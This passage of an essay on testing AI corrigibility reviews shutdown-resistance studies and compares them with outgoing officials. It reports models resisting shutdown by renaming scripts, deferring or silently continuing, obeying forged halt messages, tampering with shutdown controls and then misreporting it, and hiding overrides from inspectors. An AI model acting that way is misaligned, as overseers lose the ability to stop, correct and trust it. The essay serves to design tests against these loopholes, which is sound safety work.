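Corrigibility requires that overseers can still recognise a fault, stop the agent without doing too much harm, and get a different result afterwards. The manager can test this with a small but real correction, such as moving a doorway on the plans without telling the agent why, and then track what happens to the change. The agent should adopt it and keep it after a restart. Any agent that replaces it should work from the new plans. The crew should also be able to build the doorway while the agent is off for the day.

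Moving a doorway is an easy case, since the agent has little reason to care where the doorway goes. The manager should also try a correction that conflicts with what the agent thinks the client wants, preferably on paper before any digging starts.

The agent should help by keeping the pump instructions up to date, telling the manager when it becomes the only one who can do a job, and letting people choose its successor's training data and tests. The manager should not expect to remove all dependence, because losing any useful tool is inconvenient. But the overseers can set a limit on how much disruption a shutdown may cause them, measure it every month, and take a job away from the agent when the disruption gets close to the limit.

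## Testing shutdown behaviour in current AI models

Published tests of shutdown behaviour usually record how a model responds to a request to stop. They provide useful evidence about obedience, but most cover only the period between the request and the model's reply. A construction agent could pass such a test even if it had poured the foundations early, hidden a bad survey or left its excavators running.

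### The maths test and the clearer instructions

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish published the best-known experiment in 2026. In this maths test, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown about nine times in ten. According to Thorstad, a model learned that its next request for a problem would trigger the shutdown script, and it counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

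Those runs included no instruction to allow shutdown. Adding one to the user's message reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% once the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Perez notes that most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt instead, where developers normally put an agent's standing rules.

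In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why models resist shutdown. They used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. In the others, it typically tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the scripts. Compliance rose to 84% when the instructions warned that a shutdown message might come and that the model must comply. In some of the remaining runs, the model tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run.

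The researchers then told the model that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that the way to comply was to keep requesting problems. It complied in all 1,000 runs, and did so again when the researchers added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths. This is further evidence that conflicting instructions caused most of the resistance, and the experiment gives little reason to think the models wanted to survive.

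The runs with the original instructions are more useful for finding loopholes. A model that submits its answers early because the next step will shut it down is acting in anticipation of shutdown. Saving some maths answers this way is harmless, and many users would want it. The construction agent does the same when it pours concrete, but concrete is hard to remove.

A commenter on the post objected that a model might still see staying on as useful for its task but care more about explicit instructions, in which case clearer wording would fix one behaviour without changing the reasoning behind it. One of the researchers replied that an agent whose goals come from its instructions is much less worrying than one with lasting goals of its own, because people can add a rule that overrides the task. The researcher suggested forbidding anything that the agent's creators would disapprove of if fully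 informed. Such a rule would cover the early concrete if the agent judged correctly what its creators would think, but a test of the shutdown command alone cannot establish that it would.

### ShutdownMod's 63,000 interruptions

Biyani and colleagues tested a wider range of situations with ShutdownMod, their method of inserting shutdown requests into recorded work. The recordings came from three sources: SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, where they complete tasks by typing commands; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding assistants.

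Each of seven models was tested on 50 tasks or sessions per setting, with six kinds of request and ten interruption points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests were a plain "stop now", an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a token-budget warning.

The model could stop, defer, reject the request or ask for a signature check. The check showed whether the request came from the trusted operator, whose key was identified in the model's instructions. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Non-compliance was often much higher in separate runs without the check. On Terminal-Bench, it rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8, from 3.9% to 29.1% for Kimi K3 and from zero to 23.0% for Claude Fable 5.

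Those increases partly reflect a change in scoring. Without the check, any reply other than a decision to stop counted as non-compliance, including the empty and malformed replies that the main tests counted separately. Such replies are still a problem for an overseer who needs the agent to stop, so the table also gives the share of all replies in which the model failed to stop.

| Model | Non-compliance with the check: SWE-bench / Terminal-Bench / SWE-chat | Failed to stop on Terminal-Bench, with the check | Failed to stop on Terminal-Bench, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
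|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% / 11.7% / 6.1% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% / 8.5% / 1.7% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% / 3.9% / 1.8% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% / 1.1% / 0% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% / 0.4% / 0% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% / 0.3% / 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% / 0% / 0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

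By this measure, the check still helped six of the seven models, but DeepSeek stopped much less reliably with the check than without it. The extra options may have made it harder for DeepSeek to choose, since a fifth of its replies with the check contained no decision.

### Hurrying, deferring and silently carrying on

Without the check, models ignored the token-budget warning most often, in 20.6% of cases on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. They ignored the overseer's emergency halt in 0.9% of cases on SWE-bench and 3.1% on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 failed to stop for 70% of the budget warnings on Terminal-Bench, though it had a good record with most other requests.

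Some models treated the warning as a reason to hurry, as Kimi did when it rushed to apply its fix. With the check in place, hurrying accounted for about 14% of the non-compliant replies to budget warnings on SWE-bench. In another 24%, the model said it had nearly finished. Hurrying broke the rule "shut down when asked" because the warning included an order to terminate. Without that order, the same rush would have satisfied the rule. An assessor can test for this loophole by deleting the order and keeping the rest of the warning.

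On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine, and four-fifths of those were deferrals. The model may have been choosing its own time to stop, but it could reasonably have thought that deferring was allowed, because the instructions listed deferring and rejecting among the available actions and did not say that shutdown came before the task. In 18.5% of the non-compliant replies, the model agreed to stop, asked for no extra time and still chose "defer", probably because it misunderstood the controls.

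In 385 of the 502 non-compliant replies from the runs without the check, the model neither stopped nor said it was deferring or refusing. Confusion about the controls is a less convincing explanation for these replies, because continuing the task was not one of the listed responses. A monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them, whereas a deferral at least lets the site manager know that the construction agent is still working.

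### Stopping for the wrong person

An agent can also stop too readily. Biyani and colleagues hid the emergency-halt message in files and query results that models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, again without a signature check. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 messages and Grok 4.6 for 15. Qwen, which resisted genuine requests most often on Terminal-Bench, stopped for none. If the construction agent behaved like Gemini, a supplier could write "emergency halt" on a delivery note to keep it from cancelling a contract.

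A signature check ought to help a model reject forged shutdown requests, but the main experiment does not measure how much. All its requests were genuine, and a model that stopped without checking got full marks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, asked for a check between 7% and 23% of the time, depending on the setting, so it would probably have obeyed many forged requests too. An assessor should mix genuine and forged requests in the same test and report how often the model refuses genuine requests and how often it obeys forged ones.

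### Shortcuts around the controls

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents a benchmark that places models in simulated workplaces where breaking a rule would help them finish a job. Shutdown requests play no direct part in it, but in one of its seven tasks, the agent has to save a training run before a cost-control system ends it. In another, the agent has to submit an analysis before its machine goes out of service. In both tasks, the agent can ask for more time in approved ways or tamper with the shutdown controls.

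Ten models took a forbidden or otherwise suspect shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the approved route had the largest effect, raising the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the model that success was critical made no difference. This suggests an assessor should spend less effort on dramatic prompts and more on situations where obeying the rules means failing the task.

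In a version of the training task that permitted the shortcut, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the shutdown controls and then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. In a follow-up experiment, Gemini 3 Flash switched on a maintenance override, finished the forbidden stages of a software release and switched the override off again. An inspector who looked only at the final settings would have found nothing wrong. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such mismatches do not establish deliberate deception, but the manager would have been misinformed either way.

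The follow-up also tested a remedy, which was to let the models report that the job was blocked and to count that report as finishing it. With the approved route blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs without this option and in 4 of 18 with it. A reminder of the rules worked just as well in this small sample. The construction agent should likewise have an acceptable way to report that it cannot finish by Friday.

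### How much the evidence supports

Thorstad thinks experiments like Schlatter's support only modest conclusions about catastrophic risk. The maths test was a single task in a single study and involved no serious harm. Most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, a model that researchers already considered unusually risky, so the other twelve models' results might even be evidence against widespread resistance. Thorstad also points to the effect of clearer instructions.

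Schlatter's team agrees with part of this. They do not claim that the models had a survival drive, and they see the experiment as proof that resistance can happen. ShutdownMod answers some of the other objections. It covers 150 tasks and sessions, and Grok 4.6 almost always stopped while Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes did not, so the problem is not limited to Grok. But all its tasks were ordinary software work, and Biyani and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only goals given in the models' instructions. An agent that had picked up a harmful goal in training might resist more.

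Thorstad is right that none of this comes close to showing that future agents will resist shutdown and cause a catastrophe. Judging a shutdown criterion requires much less evidence. If the criterion requires the agent to obey with probability one, a single model that verifies a shutdown request and then keeps working is a counterexample, even if its task is harmless.

Perez adds that a model's output has no effect until the surrounding program acts on it. If that program stops carrying out the construction agent's commands, the agent's refusal to stop achieves nothing, although the cut-off does not undo what the agent has already done. An assessor should therefore test the complete system as well as the model, including who can change the program's permissions.

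### A test for each loophole

To test whether the construction agent takes irreversible steps because it expects a shutdown, the assessor can compare three versions of the same job. The first has a shutdown announced for Friday, and the second has no shutdown. In the third, the site closes on Friday but the agent continues on Monday. The assessor counts the irreversible steps the agent takes before Friday in each version. Including the third version helps separate a reaction to shutdown from a reaction to any deadline.

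*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes negotiating agents that adapted poorly to a time limit when told it only once, but did much better when reminded at every turn that time was short. If the construction agent is told about Friday's shutdown only once, on Monday morning, and behaves normally, it may have lost track of time. The assessor should repeat the date in neutral words and check that the agent knows it. The test also needs enough runs to detect a change in behaviour. If the agent pours early in 10% of runs without a shutdown and 20% with one, the assessor needs about 200 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

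To test whether an agent can influence the decision to press the shutdown button, the assessor can simulate a building site with twenty known faults, including a few serious enough that an informed manager would stop the work. The agent inspects the site and writes reports, and the manager decides from those reports alone. The assessor then compares the reports with the list of faults and asks the manager whether the full list would have changed the decision. The date of each report also matters, because a crack reported after the walls are up comes too late. The simulation should also let the agent interfere with the button, as Biyani and colleagues recommend for future work.

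Finding out what keeps running after a shutdown requires a test that executes the agent's commands. ShutdownMod blocks them, and notes that a reply of "terminate" does not establish a lasting shutdown. The assessor needs an isolated copy of the site's computer systems and a job that gives the agent a natural reason to start other processes, such as arranging nightly deliveries. Before the job starts, they list every running program, scheduled task, working password and open order. After the shutdown button is pressed, they repeat the list and account for every addition. They should check again the next morning, because a delivery order set for midnight isn't running at noon. They also need a log of changes that the agent cannot edit, in case it has switched an override on and off again.

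To test for the last loophole, the assessor stops the agent halfway through a simulated building project, corrects the plans and restarts the agent. Another copy works from the correct plans from the start. If the corrected agent's building still looks more like the old plans than the second copy's building does, the correction has not fully worked. The assessor can repeat the test with a replacement agent, and should hide the replacement's identity from any model that grades it, because models sometimes protect one another. The comparison also shows how much extra money and time a late correction takes.

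### Models that recognise a test

An agent that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), frontier models distinguish the two well above chance, and a shutdown request can itself be a sign of a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. For the SWE-chat sessions, the average estimate rose from 0.43 before the shutdown exchange to 0.79 with it. The benchmark tasks scored above 0.9 even before the request. But the same judges gave genuine transcripts from a separate collection an average of 0.81, so they tended to overestimate the probability of a test. Their scores also do not measure what the tested models thought.

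It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others, but this is only a correlation. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, decided that the testers probably wanted the job done, and did it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites some experiments in which adding or removing stated suspicions had little or no effect on models' answers, and others in which changing a model's awareness of the test shifted its behaviour.

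A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's system card, reports significant rates of test awareness that the model does not always put into words. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in just 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but this is only mildly reassuring if models can hide their suspicion or leave it unstated. Some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions in such cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions one that would not issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said low misbehaviour rates in its tests of GPT-6 Astra did not provide "substantial evidence" either way.

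Assessors can make tests harder to spot by using recorded work and interrupting it late. In the SWE-chat sessions, the judges' average estimate was 0.85 for early interruptions and 0.74 for late ones. The site manager can also log how the agent responds to every genuine stop, including routine ones for maintenance. Genuine stops give the agent no test to detect, though it may still behave differently when more is at stake.

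### What a zero rate means

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions in a change log for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

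Even in the setting tested, a result of zero failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of runs. If an agent has no failures in n independent runs, the assessor can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. For Gemini's 1,000 clean runs on the maths test, the limit is 0.3%. Fable 5 had no non-compliant replies in 3,000 tests on Terminal-Bench with the signature check, so its rate would be below 0.1% if the tests were independent. But they used only 50 tasks. If a model tends to handle all the interruptions of one task in the same way, the evidence is closer to that from 50 independent tests, and the limit is about 6%.

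That zero also depends on the definition of failure, since Fable 5 gave no decision in 6.1% of those tests. Before accepting any result of zero, an assessor should ask for the number of separate tasks, the wording of the requests and the treatment of unclear replies.

A test result of zero failures is most useful for ruling out frequent failures and for noticing when a new version gets worse. To support a claim that the construction agent ignores fewer than one request in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. If the developers then update the model or rewrite its instructions, the assessor will have tested a version that is no longer in use.

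## Outgoing officials, departing executives and over-literal employees

Governments and employers have dealt with these loopholes for much longer than AI developers. An official can obey the law and step down on the appointed day, yet leave the next government very little to decide. Such departures are frequent and well documented, so researchers have measured how people behave when they know their power is about to end and how well the usual remedies work.

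### The midnight forests

From 1891, US presidents could turn public land into forest reserves by proclamation. In February 1907, Senator Charles Fulton of Oregon attached an amendment to the Department of Agriculture's funding bill. The amendment would end this power in Oregon and five other western states. According to *History of Public Land Law Development*, it passed without serious discussion. One senator thought it came too late and doubted that the Forest Service would have the "audacity" to set aside any more land in those states.

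President Theodore Roosevelt did not want to veto the whole funding bill, but he did not want to sign it while millions of acres were open to timber companies. Gifford Pinchot, who ran the Forest Service, suggested creating the reserves first. In *The Natural Resources of the Nation*, a chapter of his autobiography, Roosevelt recalls that the Service could act at once because it had spent four years collecting field notes on which forests to protect. Clerks worked 48-hour shifts on the paperwork, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *National Forests*. On 1 and 2 March, Roosevelt issued 32 proclamations, which created 21 reserves, enlarged 11 others and covered about 16 million acres. He signed the bill on 4 March, and later wrote that his opponents were furious.

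Roosevelt obeyed the new law once it took effect, but two days earlier he had created the reserves it would have forbidden. Congress could have undone them with another law, but that would have needed Roosevelt's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. He also had some control over when his power ended, because the amendment had no effect until he signed it. An agent would have similar control if a shutdown request didn't count until the agent acknowledged it.

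Eight days passed between the amendment's introduction and the signing, which was long enough only because four years of field notes already existed. An assessor estimating what an agent could do between a warning and the press of the shutdown button should therefore include the work it has already prepared.

Many people are glad that Roosevelt reserved the forests. His *Memorandum on signing proclamation creating or increasing forest reserves* (1907) defended the proclamations as a way to keep the land from "lumber syndicates", and he may well have been right. But Congress was entitled to make that decision. An agent that pre-empts its overseers whenever it is sure they are wrong will also pre-empt them when it is sure but mistaken.

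Congress still had some ways to respond. The following year, the Forest Service struggled to get the money it needed. It could no longer rely on its own income from grazing and timber, because the 1907 act had also abolished the fund that held that income.

### The rush at the end of a presidency

Rules that federal agencies finish just before a president leaves office are now called midnight regulations. *Federal Rulemaking* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that agencies published roughly three times as many economically significant rules in the last 120 days of the first Trump administration as in ordinary periods. These are mostly rules with an effect of at least $100 million a year. Without the rules about COVID-19, the figure was 2.6 times, close to the average of 2.5 under Clinton, Bush and Obama.

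Agencies do not necessarily cut corners when they issue a rush of rules. GAO's earlier *Federal Rulemaking*, on those three presidents, found that agencies gave the public notice and a chance to comment more often in the final months than at other times. *In the Midnight Hour* (Balla, Carrigan and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 1,000 rules and also found no shortage of opportunities to take part. There were more than usual for rules that agencies had proposed early in a president's term and finished at the end. The Congressional Research Service, in *Presidential Transitions Midnight Rulemaking*, quotes a 2012 official study, which concluded that many midnight rules were "relatively routine matters" and that most seemed to come from agencies finishing work already under way.

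However, Balla and colleagues cite several studies in which the economic analysis behind midnight rules was worse than usual. Agencies consulted the public, but they often gave Congress, which could stop a rule, less time to review it than the law requires. GAO found that this was more common in the final months.

These findings are a reason not to read too much into a burst of activity. If the construction agent pours a lot of concrete on the Thursday before a shutdown, it may be trying to get the work done before it is stopped, or it may have reached the stage of the job that needs concrete. Running the same job without a shutdown would help tell the two apart.

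A deadline can also make people slow down. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections but kept control until 3 January. *After losing Congress, will Republicans finally manage to pass their agenda?* (Meyer and Dillard, 2026) reported that some of them wanted to work through weekends and holidays to pass as much as they could. *Republicans' final weeks in power may be consumed by fights* (Walker, 2026) predicted that others would develop "senioritis", the idleness of students about to graduate. An assessor who checks only for extra concrete would miss an agent that had stopped maintaining the pumps.

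### Brazilian mayors on their way out

Some of the best evidence comes from Brazil, where mayors can serve at most two terms in a row and federal auditors choose which towns to inspect by lottery. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2009) used the audit reports to show that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less federal money than mayors who could not, a difference of about $55,000 per town.

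Their explanation uses a simple model. A corrupt first-term mayor has a chance to take an amount r, but will lose the next election by taking it. The mayor behaves honestly if

r ≤ δ(μ + E)

where μ is what the mayor expects to take in a second term, E is the value of simply holding office, and δ discounts the future. If μ is 40, E is 20 and δ is 0.9, the mayor turns down anything up to 54. In the second term there is no election to lose, so the right-hand side falls to zero and the mayor takes whatever is on offer.

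The gap nearly disappeared in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, where mayors presumably had reasons to behave besides re-election. Ferraz and Finan also looked at second-term mayors who later sought higher office. These mayors still had voters to please, so under the model they should act more like first-term mayors. This check and several others supported the main result.

An official who loses an election, unlike one who reaches a term limit, knows that a rival is about to take over. Guillermo Toral's *Lame-duck governments disrupt the bureaucracy and service delivery before leaving office* compares Brazilian towns where the mayor barely lost with towns where the mayor barely won. Between the election and the handover, defeat raised dismissals of temporary workers by 42% and the hiring of permanent civil servants by 30%. Home visits, prenatal check-ups, vaccinations and other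 health services fell by 8% to 39%.

Toral's interviews suggest why. Some losing mayors dismissed staff to comply with legal limits on hiring, because they feared prosecution after leaving office. Some hired permanent staff to use up money that the winner would otherwise have spent on supporters. In that case the old mayor leaves on time, but the new one finds the payroll already committed. An agent that signs long contracts before its overseers change the plans constrains them in much the same way.

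The mayors were responsible for only part of the decline. A local health secretary quoted in MIT's *In Brazil, a look at why health care declines around elections* said that after a defeat, tenured staff "cross their arms" because nobody can hold them to account. Services also got worse before elections, whoever went on to win. Toral thinks this happened because campaigning distracted the people in charge.

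### A known last round

Departing chief executives face a milder version of the same temptation. Research spending lowers this year's profits, and the benefits often arrive after the chief executive has retired. In 1991, Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan reported that chief executives of research-intensive companies tended to spend less on research in their final years, though the effect was weaker among those who owned more shares.

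Two years later, Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman offered a more ordinary explanation for most of the changes in spending around an executive's departure. Companies in trouble cut their budgets and also replace their bosses, so the two often happen together. They did not rule out that some executives manipulate spending before leaving, but any manipulation seemed confined to companies already doing badly.

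Game theory makes a much stronger prediction. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but cooperating can score higher over many rounds because the other player may retaliate against a defection.

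If both players know that the game will last exactly ten rounds, both defect in the tenth, because nobody can retaliate afterward. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth. The same argument applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, implies that two rational players who fully trust each other's rationality will never cooperate.

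Real players do cooperate. In experiments that Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published in 1986, students played 25 games of ten rounds each. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected. They began defecting a little earlier as they played more games, as if they were slowly working through the argument. But in a much longer experiment by Andrew Mao and colleagues in 2017, 94 people played about 400 such games over 20 days, and defection stopped creeping earlier. A large minority kept cooperating until their partner defected, even though it cost them money, which was enough to sustain cooperation for most of each game.

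The argument also depends on the players knowing when the game will end. Suppose there is always a probability p of another round, and each player defects forever once the other has defected. Cooperating is then worth 3/(1 − p) and defecting 5 + p/(1 − p), so cooperating is at least as good whenever p is at least one half. Overseers might therefore want to keep the date of a shutdown secret, but this would do little about the construction agent's foundations, since a 5% daily chance of being stopped was enough to make that agent hurry.

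### Following the rules until the work fails

Employees can defeat an instruction by carrying it out exactly. This is called malicious compliance when one person does it and a work-to-rule when a union organises it. It works because no rule book describes a whole job. Workers skip pointless checks, use their judgement about the rest and help out in situations the rules don't cover, and the employer relies on all of this without asking for it.

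During a pay dispute in April 1972, three British railway unions told their members to keep strictly to the rule book and to refuse overtime and rest-day work. Services were badly disrupted across the country, with trains running late or not at all. The government asked the courts to order a ballot of the workers, a step allowed only if they were breaking their contracts. The unions replied that nobody could break a contract by obeying the employer's own rules.

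The Court of Appeal disagreed, though its three judges gave different reasons. Lord Denning thought the workers' purpose made the difference. He imagined a man hired to drive him to the station who deliberately goes so slowly that Lord Denning misses his train. The driver has broken the contract even though he has done what it says. Lord Justice Buckley relied on an unwritten duty to serve the employer's interests faithfully. Lord Justice Roskill held that employees must not follow instructions in a wholly unreasonable way that disrupts the system they are there to run.

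Roskill's version is the most useful for assessing an AI agent because it doesn't require proof of what the agent intended, and an agent can be just as disruptive by accident. A railway worker who spends twenty minutes checking carriage doors knows what the manager would prefer, but an agent told to "stop all activity on the site" might switch off the groundwater pump simply because it took the instruction literally.

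Winning in court did not get the trains running normally. The workers voted by more than five to one for further action, and the railway soon settled on better terms. A rule against unreasonable obedience gives an employer grounds for complaint, but it cannot make workers use the judgement they have withdrawn.

### Remedies and how people got round them

One obvious remedy is to shorten the time between losing power and leaving office. Until the 1930s, a new US president waited until 4 March to take office, and a new Congress normally did not meet until December of the year after its election. The Twentieth Amendment, ratified in 1933, moved the president's start date to 20 January and Congress's to 3 January. This removed months in which officials governed after voters had replaced them. But every midnight regulation that GAO counted was issued after the amendment, so eleven weeks are evidently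 still enough time to issue them. Toral also recommends shorter transitions for Brazil.

Restricting what people may do in the final period is harder, because they can anticipate the restriction. Brazil limits municipal spending, hiring and firing for three months before and after an election. According to Toral, politicians start making these changes before the limits take effect.

The United States instead lets Congress reject late rules after they are issued. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress has 60 working days to reject a new rule by a simple majority. The agency may not replace a rejected rule with one that is "substantially the same". If the session ends before the 60 days are up, the next Congress gets a fresh period. A new president and a friendly Congress can therefore strike down rules from roughly the last five months of the previous administration.

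Congress used the Congressional Review Act to repeal a rule only once in the act's first 20 years. Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) counted 42 repeals by December 2025, 22 of them from that year. These figures make the act look like a success.

But the Biden administration had moved its rush forward, and published its most important rules too early for the review to reach them. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Biden Administration's Last Year with Reg Stats* (2025) reports that agencies published 34 economically significant rules in April 2024, compared with fewer than five in an average month. It was the highest monthly total since records began under Reagan, and the increase after the election was much smaller than under Bush or Obama.

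The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) shows how well this worked. Agencies still issued more than 100 major rules during the review period that no court settlement had required, and Congress struck down two of them. Its other targets were mostly minor, such as a rule about motor vehicles in a single national park. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the article, ran the White House office that managed the timing, and the article naturally presents the result as a success of good management. For a Congress that wanted to reverse Biden's policies, it was a failure. The act did achieve something, though, because voters could see the biggest rules before the November election.

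Congress responded by reversing older decisions. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes an April 2026 vote to reverse a ban on mining in a Minnesota forest, when the ban was more than three years old. Congress could do this because the 60 days start only when an agency submits its action, and agencies had never thought to submit such bans. Overseers who can reject old decisions have more control, but nobody else can rely on those decisions. Few suppliers would deal with the construction agent if the site manager could cancel any of its orders three years later.

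Asking people to restrain themselves has often failed. In Roll Call's *Obama inches closer to midnight rules* (2012), Susan Dudley, who had run the same White House office under George W. Bush, recalled that every agency thought its own rules were important enough for an exemption. An agent told to avoid irreversible steps "except where necessary" would probably reason the same way.

Some countries have firmer customs. Once the Australian parliament has been dissolved for an election, the government avoids major decisions, important appointments and large contracts until the result is clear. These caretaker conventions are not law, but governments generally respect them. They don't cover contracts signed earlier. In September 2014, two months before an election and before the caretaker period began, the state government of Victoria signed a contract for the East West Link, a Melbourne road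 that the opposition had said it would not build. The opposition won and cancelled the road, and the state's auditor-general put the total cost to taxpayers at more than A$1.1 billion.

Doing nothing can be just as damaging. After losing New Zealand's election in July 1984, Prime Minister Robert Muldoon at first refused to carry out the devaluation the incoming government wanted, while investors were rushing to sell the currency. New Zealand later clarified its convention that an outgoing government must follow the incoming government's wishes on urgent matters. A construction agent awaiting shutdown could work under a similar rule, keeping the pumps running and referring anything else to the site manager.

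Many private employers cancel a departing employee's passwords as soon as the employee gives notice, and some pay people to stay at home until their contracts end. These measures work best when the employer chooses the departure date. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that employees who stole company information often took it in the month before they resigned, when their passwords still worked.

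Deferred pay is meant to change what people want to do. An executive who will hold shares for five years after retiring has a reason to keep paying for research. Dechow and Sloan's finding about share ownership suggests that this helps. But deferred pay can also create a new deadline. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found that companies tended to slow the growth of their investment when a large block of the chief executive's shares was about to become available for sale.

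### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

In most of these cases, people moved their activity to just before the restriction began. Brazilian mayors did this before the hiring freeze, the Biden administration before the review period and the government of Victoria before the caretaker convention took effect. This doesn't seem specific to human psychology, since any agent that plans ahead, knows the rule and still wants the forbidden result has the same reason to act early. If the construction agent must get approval for irreversible steps from Wednesday onwards, the assessor should look carefully at what it does on Tuesday.

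The comparison is weaker for the restraints on people. A retiring mayor may want another job, a good name in the town or a successor from the same party, and can still go to prison. In Ferraz and Finan's model, all of these would add to the right-hand side of the inequality. An agent that scores nothing after shutdown has none of them. Human evidence may therefore understate how badly such an agent would behave in its final period.

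Designers could try a substitute, such as scoring the building on an inspection six months after the agent finishes. Like deferred pay, this would give some agents a reason to avoid shoddy work. It would not give a utility-indifferent agent that reason if the inspection counted only after the shutdown button was pressed, because the correction term would cancel the effect of the score.

Some agents may be easier to deal with than people. Politicians mind losing office, and many believe that their opponents will do harm. An agent need not have either motive, and a utility-indifferent agent plans as if it will never be stopped, which a mayor facing a term limit cannot do. Evaluators should test each agent for hurrying before shutdown, because the human record is a poor guide to how often agents will do it.

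Agents also work much faster than human officials. Roosevelt's clerks worked continuously for several days to produce 32 proclamations, whereas an AI agent with the same field notes could probably draft them in minutes. Cutting an agent's notice from a week to an hour may therefore limit it much less than shortening the transition from four months to eleven weeks limited outgoing officials.

After an election, the new government often wants to reverse what the old one did and has staff who know where to look. But a replacement for the construction agent may come from the same developer and see nothing wrong with the old plans. The site manager cannot count on it to check the contracts for traps, and would do better to give that job to someone who opposed the building from the start.

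Overseers can test an agent in ways that an electorate cannot test an official. Toral could not observe the same mayor both winning and losing, so he compared towns where the vote was close. An assessor can run the same agent through the same week a hundred times, with and without a shutdown on Friday, and can also switch it off on Tuesday without notice.

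## Revising the criterion when a loophole is found

Designers who close a loophole in a shutdown criterion can expect the agent to adapt to the new rule. When Congress gave itself time to reject late regulations, for example, agencies began publishing their most important ones earlier. Designers can add a clause that forbids the behaviour that exploits the loophole, or redesign the agent so that it has no reason to behave that way. They can also train the agent to accept correction in general, instead of trying to foresee every case.

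### When an extra clause is enough

Suppose an inspector finds that the construction agent's excavators keep running when the shutdown button is pressed. The obvious repair is to add a clause requiring each machine to pass a test before it starts digging, in which the site manager stops it by radio. An inspector can check this in an afternoon, and the clause works however the agent was built.

It also works because the agent left out the stop function only to save a little time, and once the machines can't start without it, leaving it out saves no time.

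A clause is much less reliable when it forbids something the agent has a reason to do. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers will look for ways to do so that a penalty for deception doesn't cover. For example, a construction agent that is forbidden to make false statements can mention the crack on page 140 of a report. If it is also forbidden to bury bad news, it can report the crack promptly but in units the manager doesn't understand.

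Soares and colleagues object to a program searching for ways to harm its programmers, even if the programmers are sure the search will fail. Such a program is already faulty, and a more capable version may find a way.

This is a good argument against relying on clauses to restrain an agent that is working against its overseers, but a weaker one against clauses in general, since some failures come from haste, indifference or confusion. The designers can tell the cases apart by watching what the agent does after they add the clause. If they ban inspections during the manager's holidays and the agent starts booking them for six in the morning, they should stop adding clauses and find out why it is avoiding inspection.

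### A complete criterion with difficult words in it

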